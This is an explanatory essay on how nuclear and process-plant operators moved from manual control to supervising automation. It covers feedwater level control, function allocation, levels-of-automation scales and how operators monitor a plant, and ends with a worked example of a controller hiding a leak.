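# From Manual Control to Supervision: How the Plant Operator's Job Changed and What It Demands of the Mind

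## What plant operators did by hand and what they do now

Shift crews run nuclear reactors, coal- and gas-fired power stations, refineries and chemical works around the clock, mostly from a control room. For much of the twentieth century, a large part of their work was manual control. An operator read an instrument, decided what to change, adjusted a valve, pump or control rod, then checked the instrument again and repeated the process. Automatic equipment now does most of that. The operator sets goals, monitors the plant, diagnoses faults and intervenes when something goes wrong, while the automation runs the control loops. Engineers call this supervisory control.

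Keeping the water at the right level shows the change well, because nearly every steam plant has to do it. A coal-fired boiler makes steam by heating water in tubes. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, hot water from the core flows through tubes inside a steam generator and boils a separate body of water around them. In both, the steam flows to the turbine, and pumps push in fresh water, called feedwater, to replace it. If the level drops too low, boiler tubes burn out or the reactor loses part of its cooling, and if it rises too high, water travels along with the steam and can damage the turbine.

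### Loops, rooms and crews

A control loop has a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a quantity such as the water level. The controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and works out a correction. The actuator, usually a valve or a pump, applies the correction, and the sensor measures the new level, which closes the loop. The controller can be a machine or, under manual control, a person.

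In the early 1980s, Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, which follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in describing the supervising operator as a monitor, a planner and a problem solver. They compared supervision to an outer loop. Machines run the fast inner loops, and the operator adjusts them from outside, less often and with more delay. They also noted that the word "manual" can mislead, because control-room staff usually use it to mean turning a switch that makes a motor move a distant valve. Most of this work stopped requiring physical effort long before it stopped requiring operators to make decisions.

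A control room brings together the displays and controls of many loops. *Evaluating Remote Operations for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control* (Alivisatos, 2023) dates the idea to around the 1920s, when mass production had spread over sites too large for anyone to oversee on foot. In a typical nuclear control room, a reactor operator handles the control rods and the reactor's coolant. A turbine operator, also called the balance-of-plant operator, handles the feedwater, turbine and generator, and so usually controls the water level too. A shift supervisor directs them both and keeps track of the whole plant. Field operators work in the plant itself, where they turn valves that have no motor, check machinery and report what they find. Chemical plants divide the work similarly but use different titles. *The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer* (Nimmo, 2008) lists field, panel and chief operators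 under a shift supervisor.

### The water level, from gauge glass to screen

At first the operator stood at the boiler, watched the water level in a glass tube on its side, and adjusted a valve to let in more or less water. *A Boiler Feed Regulator with a Rising Level/Power Characteristic* (Griffey, 1964) reports that Royal Navy watchkeepers summed up the job as keeping the water in the glass. Sometimes the level dropped out of sight, and the watchkeeper could only wait a moment and hope.

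What made the job hard was that the glass could mislead. When the engines suddenly draw more steam, the pressure in the boiler falls and some of the water flashes into bubbles. The bubbles take up room, so the level rises at the very moment the boiler is losing water. Engineers call this swell, and the reverse effect shrink. A watchkeeper who trusted the glass alone would cut the feedwater just as the engines used more of it. (Even the experts had not settled what a regulator should ideally do in that moment, as Griffey complained.)

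Inventors began to automate this loop early. In 1853 *Sloan's Patent Hydrostat for Steam Boilers*, a notice in Scientific American, praised a device that combined a level gauge, a feedwater regulator and an alarm. The first regulators drew their power from the boiler's steam or water pressure, and friction made many sluggish. By the 1960s the navy's guided-missile destroyers had powered regulators that sensed steam flow and feedwater flow as well as level. In one recorded run, steam demand rose by about 70 percent in 90 seconds. Feedwater flow began to rise after about ten seconds, and the water level rose about three inches, then settled without the watchkeeper's help.

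In the second stage, operators moved indoors to a long panel with a separate controller for each loop. In the chemical plants Nimmo describes, the controllers were at first pneumatic and recorded their readings on clockwork-driven paper charts. Newcomers started as "chart changers", replacing the paper and filling the pens every shift. The later switch to electronic controllers did not much change the division of labour.

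The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, a training text last revised in 1998, describes how an automatic controller regulates the water level in a steam generator. The controller calculates two error signals, one by subtracting feedwater flow from steam flow and the other by subtracting the actual level from the desired level. It delays the second signal so that a brief swell in the level does not shut the feedwater valve. It then adds the two signals, moves the valve in proportion to the combined error, and keeps adjusting it until no error remains, to bring the water to the desired level. An operator can take over the valve at any time.

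This system works automatically only between 15 and 100 percent of full power. During start-up the operator controls the level by hand, and the manual's figures suggest how little room there is for error. The level instruments span eight feet, so one percent on the dial is about an inch. The reactor trips, or shuts down automatically, at 21 percent. The desired level is 44 percent at full power, which leaves a margin of roughly 22 inches, and 33 percent at no load, which leaves less than a foot.

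The process is also hardest to control at low power. *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control* (Thomas, Whaley and Federico, 2012) explains that adding feedwater makes the level drop before it rises, because the cold water shrinks the boiling mixture. It compares this to a car that veers right for a moment when the driver steers left. The effect is larger when the feedwater is colder, and there is little to warm it before the turbine is running. Flow readings are also poor, because the meters rely on a pressure drop that varies with the square of the flow. At 15 percent flow, the signal is only about 2 percent of its full value and is lost in noise. The operator also has to switch from small bypass valves to large main ones, and bring pumps into service, without upsetting the level.

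Thomas and colleagues at the reactor vendor Westinghouse report that nearly 40 percent of reactor trips in Westinghouse plants from 1979 to 1985 were connected in some way with feedwater control. Many of these trips happened under manual control, often with several operators sharing the job. The 40 percent does not measure human error, because the automatic controls of the day were sometimes too unstable to use. The plants' owners first tried better procedures, training and displays. Results still depended on which crew was on shift, so the owners turned to improving the automation.

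Computers brought the third stage, which started in the process industries. The RW-300, the first computer sold for process use, went fully online on 12 March 1959, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Taking a Look Back at Control*. It ran a polymerization process for the oil company Texaco, and the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* credits it with higher efficiency and lower catalyst costs. Many early computers adjusted the set points of the controllers on the panel, as a human supervisor would, and did not move the valves directly. In a mill engineer's recollection, *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), the knobs on the panel turned by themselves, which the engineer found a bit spooky. The optimizing programs worked, but the engineer often found the process running in manual, and the computer ended up as little more than a data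 logger.

The distributed control system proved more durable. It spreads many small digital controllers through the plant and connects them to shared screens. The first trial installations were in 1975, at sites including an Exxon refinery in Ontario and a copper smelter in Utah (McMahon, 2005, *Three decades of DCS technology*). American nuclear plants were slow to follow. Their first wave of digital feedwater upgrades came in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Thomas and colleagues. The upgraded systems could also control water level at low power and switch between valves automatically. Some plants waited far longer. McGuire and Catawba, near Charlotte, North Carolina, automated low-power level control in a four-year project that began in 2006. Controlling the level by hand was tricky and occasionally caused reactor trips, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Moves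 to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*.

In the fourth stage, the fully digital control room, screens replace nearly the whole panel. Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, among the first new American reactors in decades, opened its main control room in 2019. The plant still needs crews, and Southern Company's *Vogtle Unit 3 main control room begins operations* gives a figure of about 70 operators to staff Units 3 and 4 around the clock.

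| Stage | What the operator sees | What the operator decides | What the operator touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the boiler, by hand | Water in a gauge glass | Whether a change in level is real or only swell or shrink, and how much water to admit | The feedwater valve |
| Panel, steady running | Level and flow dials, paper charts | Whether the controller is doing its job | Usually nothing; the auto/manual switch if it is not |
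| Panel, start-up | The same dials, with unreliable flow readings | Every change in feedwater, and when to change valves and pumps | Valve and pump controls, again and again |
| Distributed control system | Level, trends and alarms on a few shared screens | Which display to open, and whether to change a set point or take over | Keyboard and on-screen controls |
| Fully digital control room | Plant overview, trends and the state of the automation | Whether the automation has the situation right, and whether to let it go on | On-screen commands that start, stop or override a sequence |

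### What went, what stayed and what was new

Operators first stopped making constant small corrections and using chart paper. According to Nimmo, the manual work that remained in chemical plants was mostly what engineers found too difficult or expensive to automate, such as starting certain machines, turning big valves, and inspecting safety equipment before a start-up. Steam generators largely fit this pattern. For years, automation controlled the water level when that was easy, and operators took over when it was hard, an example of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation.

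Operators also still improvised. Kisner and colleagues recount that during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, an operator rewired an electrical panel, a step nobody had planned for, to get around dead circuit breakers and power a set of pumps that could cool the core.

The operator's work now consists largely of checking on machines. Kisner and colleagues list tasks that hardly exist for someone reading a gauge glass, such as confirming that a signal is genuine, confirming that an automatic system has done what it should, and spotting a slow drift before it triggers an alarm. They cite a survey of 381 American reactor operators in which monitoring took up to 36 percent of working time and diagnosing abnormal performance about 10 percent. Those operators worked at analog panels, so much of the job was already supervision before screens arrived. Machines have since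 taken over some of the checking. The new systems at McGuire and Catawba detect a bad signal and switch to a good one.

Mental workload is the demand of a task relative to the operator's limited mental capacity. Researchers often measure it by asking operators to rate it on a questionnaire. Feeding water to a steam generator by hand keeps workload high throughout start-up. Supervising an automatic loop may demand very little for weeks and then a great deal within a minute.

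Situation awareness is knowing the plant's present state, what it means and where it is heading. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) takes this three-part definition from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. For the water level in a steam generator, it means seeing that the level has risen, recognizing that the rise is swell and that the generator is losing water, and expecting the level to fall shortly. An operator can see the rise without understanding what it means or expecting the fall. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a crew misjudged how much water was in the reactor itself.

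Nimmo argues that chemical operators lost some of this awareness when they moved to screens. A panel operator could see a whole wall of trends at a glance, whereas the early distributed systems showed only a small part of the process at a time, handled trends badly and used more alarms to compensate. Companies also found that some good panel operators never adapted to the new consoles. This is a consultant's recollection, without measurements, but it plausibly explains why a technically better system could leave its operator knowing less.

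### An uneven change

Regulators have known about this shift for decades. A 1983 report for the NRC, quoted by NRC staff in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), observed that technology had altered the human role in systems, "changing his function from that of continuous control element to that of supervisor". In *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the operator to become a "situation manager" who would handle the unexpected.

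In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026), NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green describe the operator's job at the reactors now coming up for licensing in much the same terms. Operators will do little by hand in routine running, and their role will move toward "monitoring, diagnosing, and managing exceptions". They add a point missing from the 1983 sentence, which is that operators used to pick up vibration and sound as well as readings, but in the new plants will depend entirely on what the displays show.

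The 1983 report described the change as past, yet Morrow and Hughes Green, writing later, placed it in the future. They differ partly because the older sentence was about technical systems in general, and partly because nuclear plants last a long time and owners replace their controls slowly. In January 2026 the NRC (2026) acknowledged that much of the American fleet still relies on analog controls. In the same announcement, it approved Limerick, in Pennsylvania, to become the first operating US plant to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. The control-room simulator at the Surry plant still has 1960s-era controls, and a manager there told Gallier, in *Modernizing I&C for operations and maintenance, one phase at a time*, that young interns typically ask what all this stuff is. The change came sooner in some other countries. Kisner and colleagues already described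 Canada's CANDU reactors as highly automatic and computer-driven, and an interview in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) called digital control the norm in France, South Korea and China.

Analog controls can also be automatic. The Westinghouse level controller could run on analog hardware and still hold the water level for months without help, while a plant full of screens may leave some steps to the operator. The US patent *Feedwater control over full power range for pressurized water reactor steam generators* describes a later American design, System 80+, in which feedwater control was automatic from 5 percent power upward and manual below that. Kisner and colleagues found that the level of automation, or how much of a task the machine does without the person, varied widely between systems in the same plant.

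The mix of manual control and supervision also changes with what the plant is doing. Start-up takes a reactor through conditions that its automatic controls may not cover, so the crew can be doing both kinds of work at once. In the plant described in the NRC's training manual, an operator bringing the reactor up to its first few percent of power sets a steam pressure, and twelve valves open and close automatically to hold it. At the same panel and power level, someone still controls the flow of water to the steam generators by hand.

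## How work is divided between operators and automation

For low-power operation, that plant's designers automated the steam valves and had a person control the feedwater. Engineers call such decisions function allocation. A function is something the plant has to do, such as keeping enough water in the steam generators, and designers can assign it to people, to automation or to a mixture of the two. They can also design the plant to perform a function through natural physical processes, for example by letting hot water rise and cold water sink so that a core stays cool without a pump.

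### From a list of functions to a job

Much of the guidance on function allocation for nuclear plants builds on a procedure that Pulliam, Price and colleagues wrote for the NRC in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (1983). The design team first divides the plant's work into functions and picks a tentative engineering solution for each. For each function, the team then asks whether automation is mandatory, perhaps because a regulation requires it, and whether it is technically feasible. The team asks the same two questions about a human operator.

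If the answers don't settle how to assign the function, the team divides it into smaller pieces based on what each demands of the senses, mind and hands, then goes through the questions again. Where a person and a machine could both do a piece well, the team chooses the one it prefers, or uses other criteria if it has no preference.

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) reproduces a chart by Price for deciding whether a person or automation should perform a function. One axis is how well a person would perform it, and the other is how well automation would. If only one performs well, that one gets the function. If both perform well, the designer prefers the better one, or uses other criteria if they are about equal. If both perform badly, the designer has to rethink the function itself. Feedwater control at low power probably belonged in this last category in the early 1980s,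 when neither operators nor automation did it reliably.

The chart is less exact than it looks. A designer needs performance data to place a function on it, but Price later conceded that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will" (quoted in Jamieson and Skraaning, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, 2018). In practice, teams rely heavily on expert judgment.

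The last step is to test the resulting job. Pulliam and colleagues list six tests: whether people can do the assigned tasks, whether the tasks stay within human limits, whether the cost is acceptable, whether the human factors design is adequate, whether operators have enough support for their thinking, and whether the job is satisfying. For an existing control room, the procedure omits the tests of cost, human factors design and job satisfaction.

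Operators can be given too much to do even when each task, taken alone, is sensibly assigned. An operator who can control feedwater by hand and can bring a pump into service may not manage both while the reactor's power is rising. The NRC therefore tells its reviewers to consider all the functions assigned to people together, as Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes explain in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (2022). Reviewers also have to count the work of monitoring automatic functions, detecting their failures and taking over.

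This procedure does not suit existing plants well. Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, notes that it assumes the design starts from scratch, whereas an owner replacing old controls usually buys a commercial system that allows only a limited number of ways to divide the work. Kovesdi also found few public examples of anyone applying the procedure to a real plant.

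### The Fitts list and the leftovers

The best-known guide to dividing work between people and machines comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, that compared their abilities. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the list. On this list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognizing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, computing, storing information briefly and doing many things at once.

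By this list, a machine should hold a water level steady, since the task is repetitive and needs quick, smooth corrections, and a person should work out why the level keeps falling while the feedwater pump is running. Plants divide the job roughly this way today, so the list has some use, and designers still use versions of it.

Fitts's list is no longer enough to decide how to divide work between people and machines, partly because machines have improved. Thomas Sheridan writes in *Automation as alien* that sensors and computers now exceed people in many of the abilities Fitts gave to people. A designer could update the list, but it would still treat people and machines as substitutes for each other, which is the harder problem. O'Hara and Higgins object that many functions need both, and that automating a function changes the operator's job as well as shrinking it. For example, once a controller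 moves the feedwater valve, somebody has to check the controller.

The US Department of Defense tried to fix the list's problems with a worksheet on which analysts score the operator and the machine against weighted criteria. If the totals are close, the analysts assign the function to both, but they still have to work out how the two will share it.

In practice, many designers skipped the comparison. According to O'Hara and Higgins, a common philosophy was to automate everything that technology allowed and leave the rest to people. Researchers call this the leftover problem. The operator is left with a set of unrelated tasks that engineers could not automate, or could not automate cheaply. Controlling feedwater during start-up was one such task.

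A designer can also decide first which functions people must perform, then automate the rest. The decision tree in Dickerson's NRC slides, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms*, includes this as one option where safety does not require full automation. This approach keeps the human role from becoming an afterthought, but the designer still has to determine what people must do, and the Fitts list is a weak guide to that.

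### Scales for sharing a task

Designers need a way to describe how people and automation share a function. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, ranked ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
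| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

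The scale mostly concerns decisions and actions, but an operator also has to gather information and make sense of it. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Some researchers combine level and stage into a single measure, the degree of automation, which rises as the level increases and as the machine takes on later stages.

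The four stages fit the history of water-level control quite well. A watchkeeper at the gauge glass did all four. At a control panel during start-up, sensors acquire the information and the operator does the rest, except physically moving the valve. Above 15 percent power, the automatic controller measures the level and flows, calculates the error, selects a correction and moves the valve.

The NRC uses a shorter, five-level scale written for nuclear plants. The descriptions below follow O'Hara and Higgins, and the right-hand column gives a feedwater example for each level.

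| NRC level | Who does what | Keeping the water level in a steam generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Operators do everything | The operator adjusts the valve throughout start-up |
| 2. Shared operation | Automation does some of the tasks | The controller works above 15 percent power and the operator below it |
| 3. Operation by consent | Automation acts when operators direct it to | The system proposes a change of valves and waits for approval |
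| 4. Operation by exception | Automation runs by itself except in particular situations; operators approve critical decisions and may intervene | The system announces a change of valves and makes it unless the operator objects |
| 5. Autonomous operation | Operators cannot normally disable the automation; they monitor it and back it up where possible | A controller with no manual setting keeps the level |

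Level 3 corresponds to management by consent (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), and level 4 to management by exception (level 6). Suppose a reactor is starting up and the small bypass valve can barely supply enough feedwater, so the plant must switch to the large main valve. Under management by consent, the switch happens only if the operator approves it when a message appears. An operator who is busy with a pump may not respond, and the bypass valve may then supply too little water as power rises. Under management by exception, the operator has, say, thirty seconds to object after the message appears. If the operator is too busy to respond, the switch goes ahead, even if a faulty flow reading prompted it.

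The two arrangements can use identical software until the message appears, but they differ in what happens if the operator does nothing, so different mistakes are likely in each. Consent also requires the operator to act at every step, which affects workload.

The ordinary level controller is harder to classify. It acts without asking for approval, which suggests level 5 on the NRC's scale, but the operator can take over the valve at any time, which suggests level 4. If the whole process from a cold start to full power is counted, it would be shared operation, level 2. On the older scale, its level depends on whether displaying a reading on a dial counts as informing the operator, or only as making the information available when the operator looks.

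### What the literature offers, and a third place to put a function

The NRC's guidance still rests on research from the early 1980s, so its staff checked whether anything better had appeared. For *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues searched three databases with 64 keywords for work published after 1983. They screened 8,729 titles, then 2,088 abstracts, with two reviewers reading each abstract independently. They read the full text of 638 sources, then read 164 of them in detail. The final set contained 123 sources, including some found through reference lists.

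Qualitative methods, which describe possible divisions of work in words without calculating which is best, were the most common. According to Dickerson's slides, 39 percent of the sources used only qualitative methods, 27 percent mixed qualitative and quantitative methods, and 24 percent used only quantitative methods. The remaining 10 percent did not fit any of these categories. The team found no meaningful trend toward quantitative methods over time.

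Few of the sources mentioned the Fitts list, though many still divided work by comparing the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines. Most of those that discussed how to keep people involved favoured moderate automation, which acts either only with the operator's consent or unless the operator objects. This agreement deserves some caution because the review counted researchers' recommendations and did not pool their measurements of performance. It also discarded the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 hits, which the team justified by the size of topics such as levels of automation. The team found 44 more sources by following up reference lists, but could still have missed some.

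The review departs most from the older methods where it covers functions that neither people nor automation perform. An inherent safety characteristic is a physical property that removes a hazard. In large water-cooled reactors, for instance, the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor gets hotter, without any signal or machinery. A passive safety feature is an engineered feature that relies on gravity, natural circulation or pressure differences. Both can do work that designers would once have given to an operator or a pump.

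Dickerson and colleagues illustrate this with a burst tube in a steam generator. Automation shuts down the reactor, or the operator does if automation fails. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, which includes stopping its feedwater, closing its main steam valve and sending auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. Meanwhile, natural circulation carries heat away from the core, which the operator only has to monitor. Designers could also automate the isolation steps, freeing the operator for harder decisions.

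A function that relies on physics can still depend on people. A maintenance worker who leaves a valve closed can block natural circulation, and the operator can notice this only by knowing what the flow should look like. The categories also overlap somewhat. The review lists natural circulation among the forces that passive features use, but its example calls it an inherent characteristic. Still, the distinction matters for licensing. A rule the NRC proposed in October 2024 would require applicants to show how they divide safety functions among active systems, passive features and inherent characteristics, and some designers hope to need no operator action at all.

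### Changing the division during operation

Adaptive automation changes the division of work while the plant is running, rather than keeping the one the designer fixed in advance. It is meant to give operators more help when they are overloaded and more work when they have too little, so that they stay alert and keep their skills.

A system that shifts tasks between operators and automation needs configurations that each define who does what, and a trigger that switches between them. The trigger can be an operator's command, a plant event, a drop in the operator's performance, or a sign of strain such as a change in heart rate. O'Hara and Higgins describe a trade-off. If operators have to request help, they must do so when they are already busy, and some will not bother. If the system switches by itself, operators may lose track of what they are responsible for. A badly chosen threshold makes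 this worse, because an operator whose performance hovers around it could gain and lose the same task every few seconds.

Nuclear examples are scarce. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a system for normal operations that the operator can set to one of three modes. In the first, operators do everything. In the second, the system monitors the plant and gives advice. In the third, it carries out the control actions but prompts the operator to make any change to a safety system. If the reactor or turbine trips, the system returns to manual. This may be prudent, since the system was not designed for emergencies, but it also means operators must take over at a difficult moment, much as they did with the old feedwater controllers.

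FITNESS, a simulator-based prototype control room from the French utility EDF, let operators choose during operation how much of a procedure to automate.

O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. They found very little research on it in nuclear plants, so most of the support comes from other fields. The sources in Dickerson and colleagues' review were more positive, and all those that discussed keeping people involved favored a changing division of work over a fixed one.

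The NRC is less well prepared for adaptive automation. Higgins and colleagues checked its review guidance line by line and found it adequate for some matters, such as how operators monitor the automation and detect its failures. But the guidance on allocation is written only for fixed levels of automation and an operator whose role stays the same. The main guidelines on control-room design do not cover how many configurations a system should have, how long each should last, which triggers suit which tasks, or where to set the thresholds. A reviewer could therefore judge whether the screen shows the current configuration clearly, but would have little basis for judging whether the system should have changed it.

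### Whether anyone can assign a level reliably

All of this assumes that people can agree on how automated a task is. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent many years running simulator studies with nuclear operators, came to doubt that they can. Part of their evidence comes from a 1998 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Its researchers wanted the work to be realistic, so they did not try to vary the automation separately from the task. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios and classified them by level of automation.

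Twenty years later, Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, tried to verify those classifications from technical information about the scenarios. They considered how many automatic devices were involved, how long these were active, and how much operators had done by hand in place of the automation. The devices ranged from simple controllers to programs that switch on whole groups of equipment in sequence. From this information they calculated several indices. One subtracted manual work from automatic activity, another compared the time spent on each, and others ignored the manual work or treated each kind of device separately.

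The indexes gave widely different results, and the two researchers could not match them to the experts' classification. The researchers could justify almost any level of automation for a scenario by choosing a suitable formula. In what they called a pessimistic interpretation, the level of automation may be an abstraction with no basis in real work.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The experiment used only six scenarios and deliberately mixed the automation with the task, and the experts could have been wrong. Each scenario also involved many devices doing different things, so a single number left out much of that variation. The result is a good reason to distrust a level of automation assigned to a whole control room or a whole start-up. It is weaker evidence against assigning a level to a single step, such as the change of feedwater valves, where an engineer can check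 whether the system waits for approval.

Other industries have also had trouble applying levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that had written strict levels into their policies. Pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways that do not fit a single scale from less to more automation, and several airlines dropped the levels. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

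David Kaber, a human factors researcher, has defended the scales. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepts that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results, but considers the scales handy and the best researchers can offer designers. Kaber would keep them until something better appears, and would add detail so that they predict performance better. Kaber also points out that the car industry adopted its own scale for automated driving. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a handy model with poor predictions could mislead the designer of a dangerous plant, and that more than six decades is long enough to wait for improvement.

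Sheridan, who helped create the first scale, also has doubts. In a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan suggests that function allocation may never become a science, and expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism is most damaging when a designer uses a level to predict how well operators will perform, including whether more automation will make failures harder to handle. The NRC's reviewers also use levels for a more modest purpose, to organize the questions they ask an applicant. For the change of feedwater valves, those questions would include who starts the change, who can stop it and how the operator finds out that it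 has happened.

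## Monitoring a plant under automatic control

A change of feedwater valves takes minutes. For most of a shift at full power, operators have no such task, and their main job is to notice if something goes wrong. Automation also monitors for abnormalities and can shut the plant down automatically, but the operators remain responsible for safety, as Lane and Davey (2006) point out in *Supporting Human Performance in Operations*.

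Monitoring involves four decisions: what to look at, how often to look, what to compare the reading with, and when a difference is worth investigating. Checking the water level in a steam generator every few minutes might be enough when the plant is running steadily, but not nearly enough while power is changing. The obvious comparison is with the set point, but the operator might also compare the level with its value an hour ago, with the levels in the plant's other steam generators, or with the feedwater flow. A small dip may not need investigating if a colleague has just started a pump, but it is more likely to if nobody has changed anything.

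Official guidance only partly settles how operators should monitor a plant. The US Department of Energy's *Monitoring the Main Control Panels* (1993) tells staff to scan the panels frequently, concentrate on trends, and find the cause of any abnormality promptly. But operators cannot give equal attention to everything they could monitor. A nuclear control room typically has hundreds of indicators, and the plant has thousands of quantities an operator could follow (Su and Yurcik, *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks*, 2005).

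### What operators did when researchers watched them

In the 1990s Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns went into working control rooms at two Canadian nuclear plants to see how operators made these choices. According to Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design*, the older plant had almost entirely analog instruments, and the newer one had slightly more computer equipment. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) reports that the team observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours in total.

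Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, found that readings moved and alarms came in all the time during normal running, mostly for harmless reasons. The hard part of monitoring was picking out the few changes that mattered and following them up. Researchers had often assumed that operators were waiting for a faint sign of trouble on an otherwise still panel.

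According to Su and Yurcik's summary of the study, much of this noise arose because some instrument or component was always missing, broken or under repair. A strange reading did not necessarily mean that the plant was behaving strangely. The same alarm could appear because a component had failed or because a maintenance crew was working on it, and an operator who did not know about the maintenance could not tell which from the panel.

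Operators therefore collected background knowledge by talking to the outgoing crew at shift changeover, reading the logs, speaking to field operators and walking through the plant. They learned which readings to expect, and so which ones to question.

The operators also altered the control room to suit themselves. They found ways to suppress changes that carried no information, make important readings stand out, and leave themselves visible reminders. Sometimes they created an indicator or alarm that the designers had not provided. For instance, an operator waiting for a tank to fill could move an alarm limit to just below the full mark, so that the alarm would sound when the tank was nearly full. Roth calls such changes "finishing the design". They take skill, but an operator who forgets to move the limit back loses the original alarm.

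Operators still needed these habits with newer equipment. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) reports about 88 hours of observation with eleven operators in a more modern, computer-based control room. They used largely the same strategies as operators in the older rooms, but usually had to carry them out differently.

At Darlington, a Canadian plant with screens at its control room consoles and panels, the staff settled on their own standard set of displays for steady running at full power. Davey, Tonello and Rivera, in *Control Room Monitoring of Process Conditions and Identification of Improvements*, found that the staff had no such set for outages. The plant had a set of displays for upsets, but operators did not use it because it lacked the information they needed.

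These studies are good evidence of what monitoring involves but weaker evidence of how well operators do it, because the researchers recorded strategies and did not introduce faults to see how many the operators would miss. People also tend to work more carefully when they are being observed.

### How a controller can hide a fault

Noise makes a fault hard to pick out, but an automatic controller can remove the signs of the fault from the reading an operator would naturally check.

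Suppose a tank supplies a process with 100 kilograms of water per second, so it needs an inflow of 100 kg/s to keep its level steady. Its inlet valve can supply up to 200 kg/s. The tank springs a leak that grows by 2 kg/s every minute. A low-level alarm sounds once the tank has lost a net 10,000 kg.

If the inflow stays fixed at 100 kg/s, the leak after *t* minutes is 2*t* kg/s, or 120*t* kg per minute. Because the leak grows steadily from zero, its average rate is half that, 60*t* kg per minute, and the total loss is 60*t*² kg. The alarm sounds when 60*t*² = 10,000, which gives *t* = √166.7, or about 12.9 minutes. The leak is then about 26 kg/s.

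With an ideal automatic level controller, the valve opens to match the growing leak, and the level does not move. This continues until minute 50, when the leak reaches 100 kg/s and the valve is supplying its maximum of 200 kg/s. The shortfall then grows by 2 kg/s each minute, as it did from the start without the controller, so the alarm comes 12.9 minutes later, about 62.9 minutes after the leak began. By then the leak is about 126 kg/s and roughly 237,000 kg of water has escaped, compared with 10,000 kg at the alarm without the controller.

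The table assumes that flow through the valve is proportional to how far it is open.

| Minutes since leak began | Leak (kg/s) | Net loss with fixed inflow (kg) | Net loss with controller (kg) | Valve opening with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 6,000 | 0 | 60% |
| 12.9 | 26 | 10,000 (alarm) | 0 | 63% |
| 30 | 60 | | 0 | 80% |
| 50 | 100 | | 0 | 100% |
| 62.9 | 126 | | 10,000 (alarm) | 100% |

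An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong for 50 minutes. The operator could detect the leak from the valve position, because the valve keeps opening wider although the process is drawing no more water. The flow meters would show it too. After ten minutes, 120 kg/s enters the tank and the process receives 100 kg/s, so 20 kg/s must be going somewhere else.

The controller helps when a leak is small. If the leak stopped growing at 90 kg/s, the controller could hold the level indefinitely, although the low-level alarm would never sound and somebody would have to find the leak some other way. But the controller also uses up the valve's spare capacity without anyone deciding that it should. If the inflow is fixed, an operator who hears the alarm at minute 13 can open the valve further and has about 37 minutes before the leak exceeds what the valve can supply. When the controller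 is running, the valve is already fully open by the time the alarm sounds.

An alarm on the valve itself would help. If it were set at 60 percent open, it would sound after ten minutes, but it would also sound whenever the process legitimately needed 120 kg/s.

A leaking tube in a steam generator produces the opposite pattern. Water from the reactor enters through the hole, and the controller cuts back the feedwater to hold the level. The level again looks normal, but the feedwater flow is lower than the steam flow, which is a clue to the leak.

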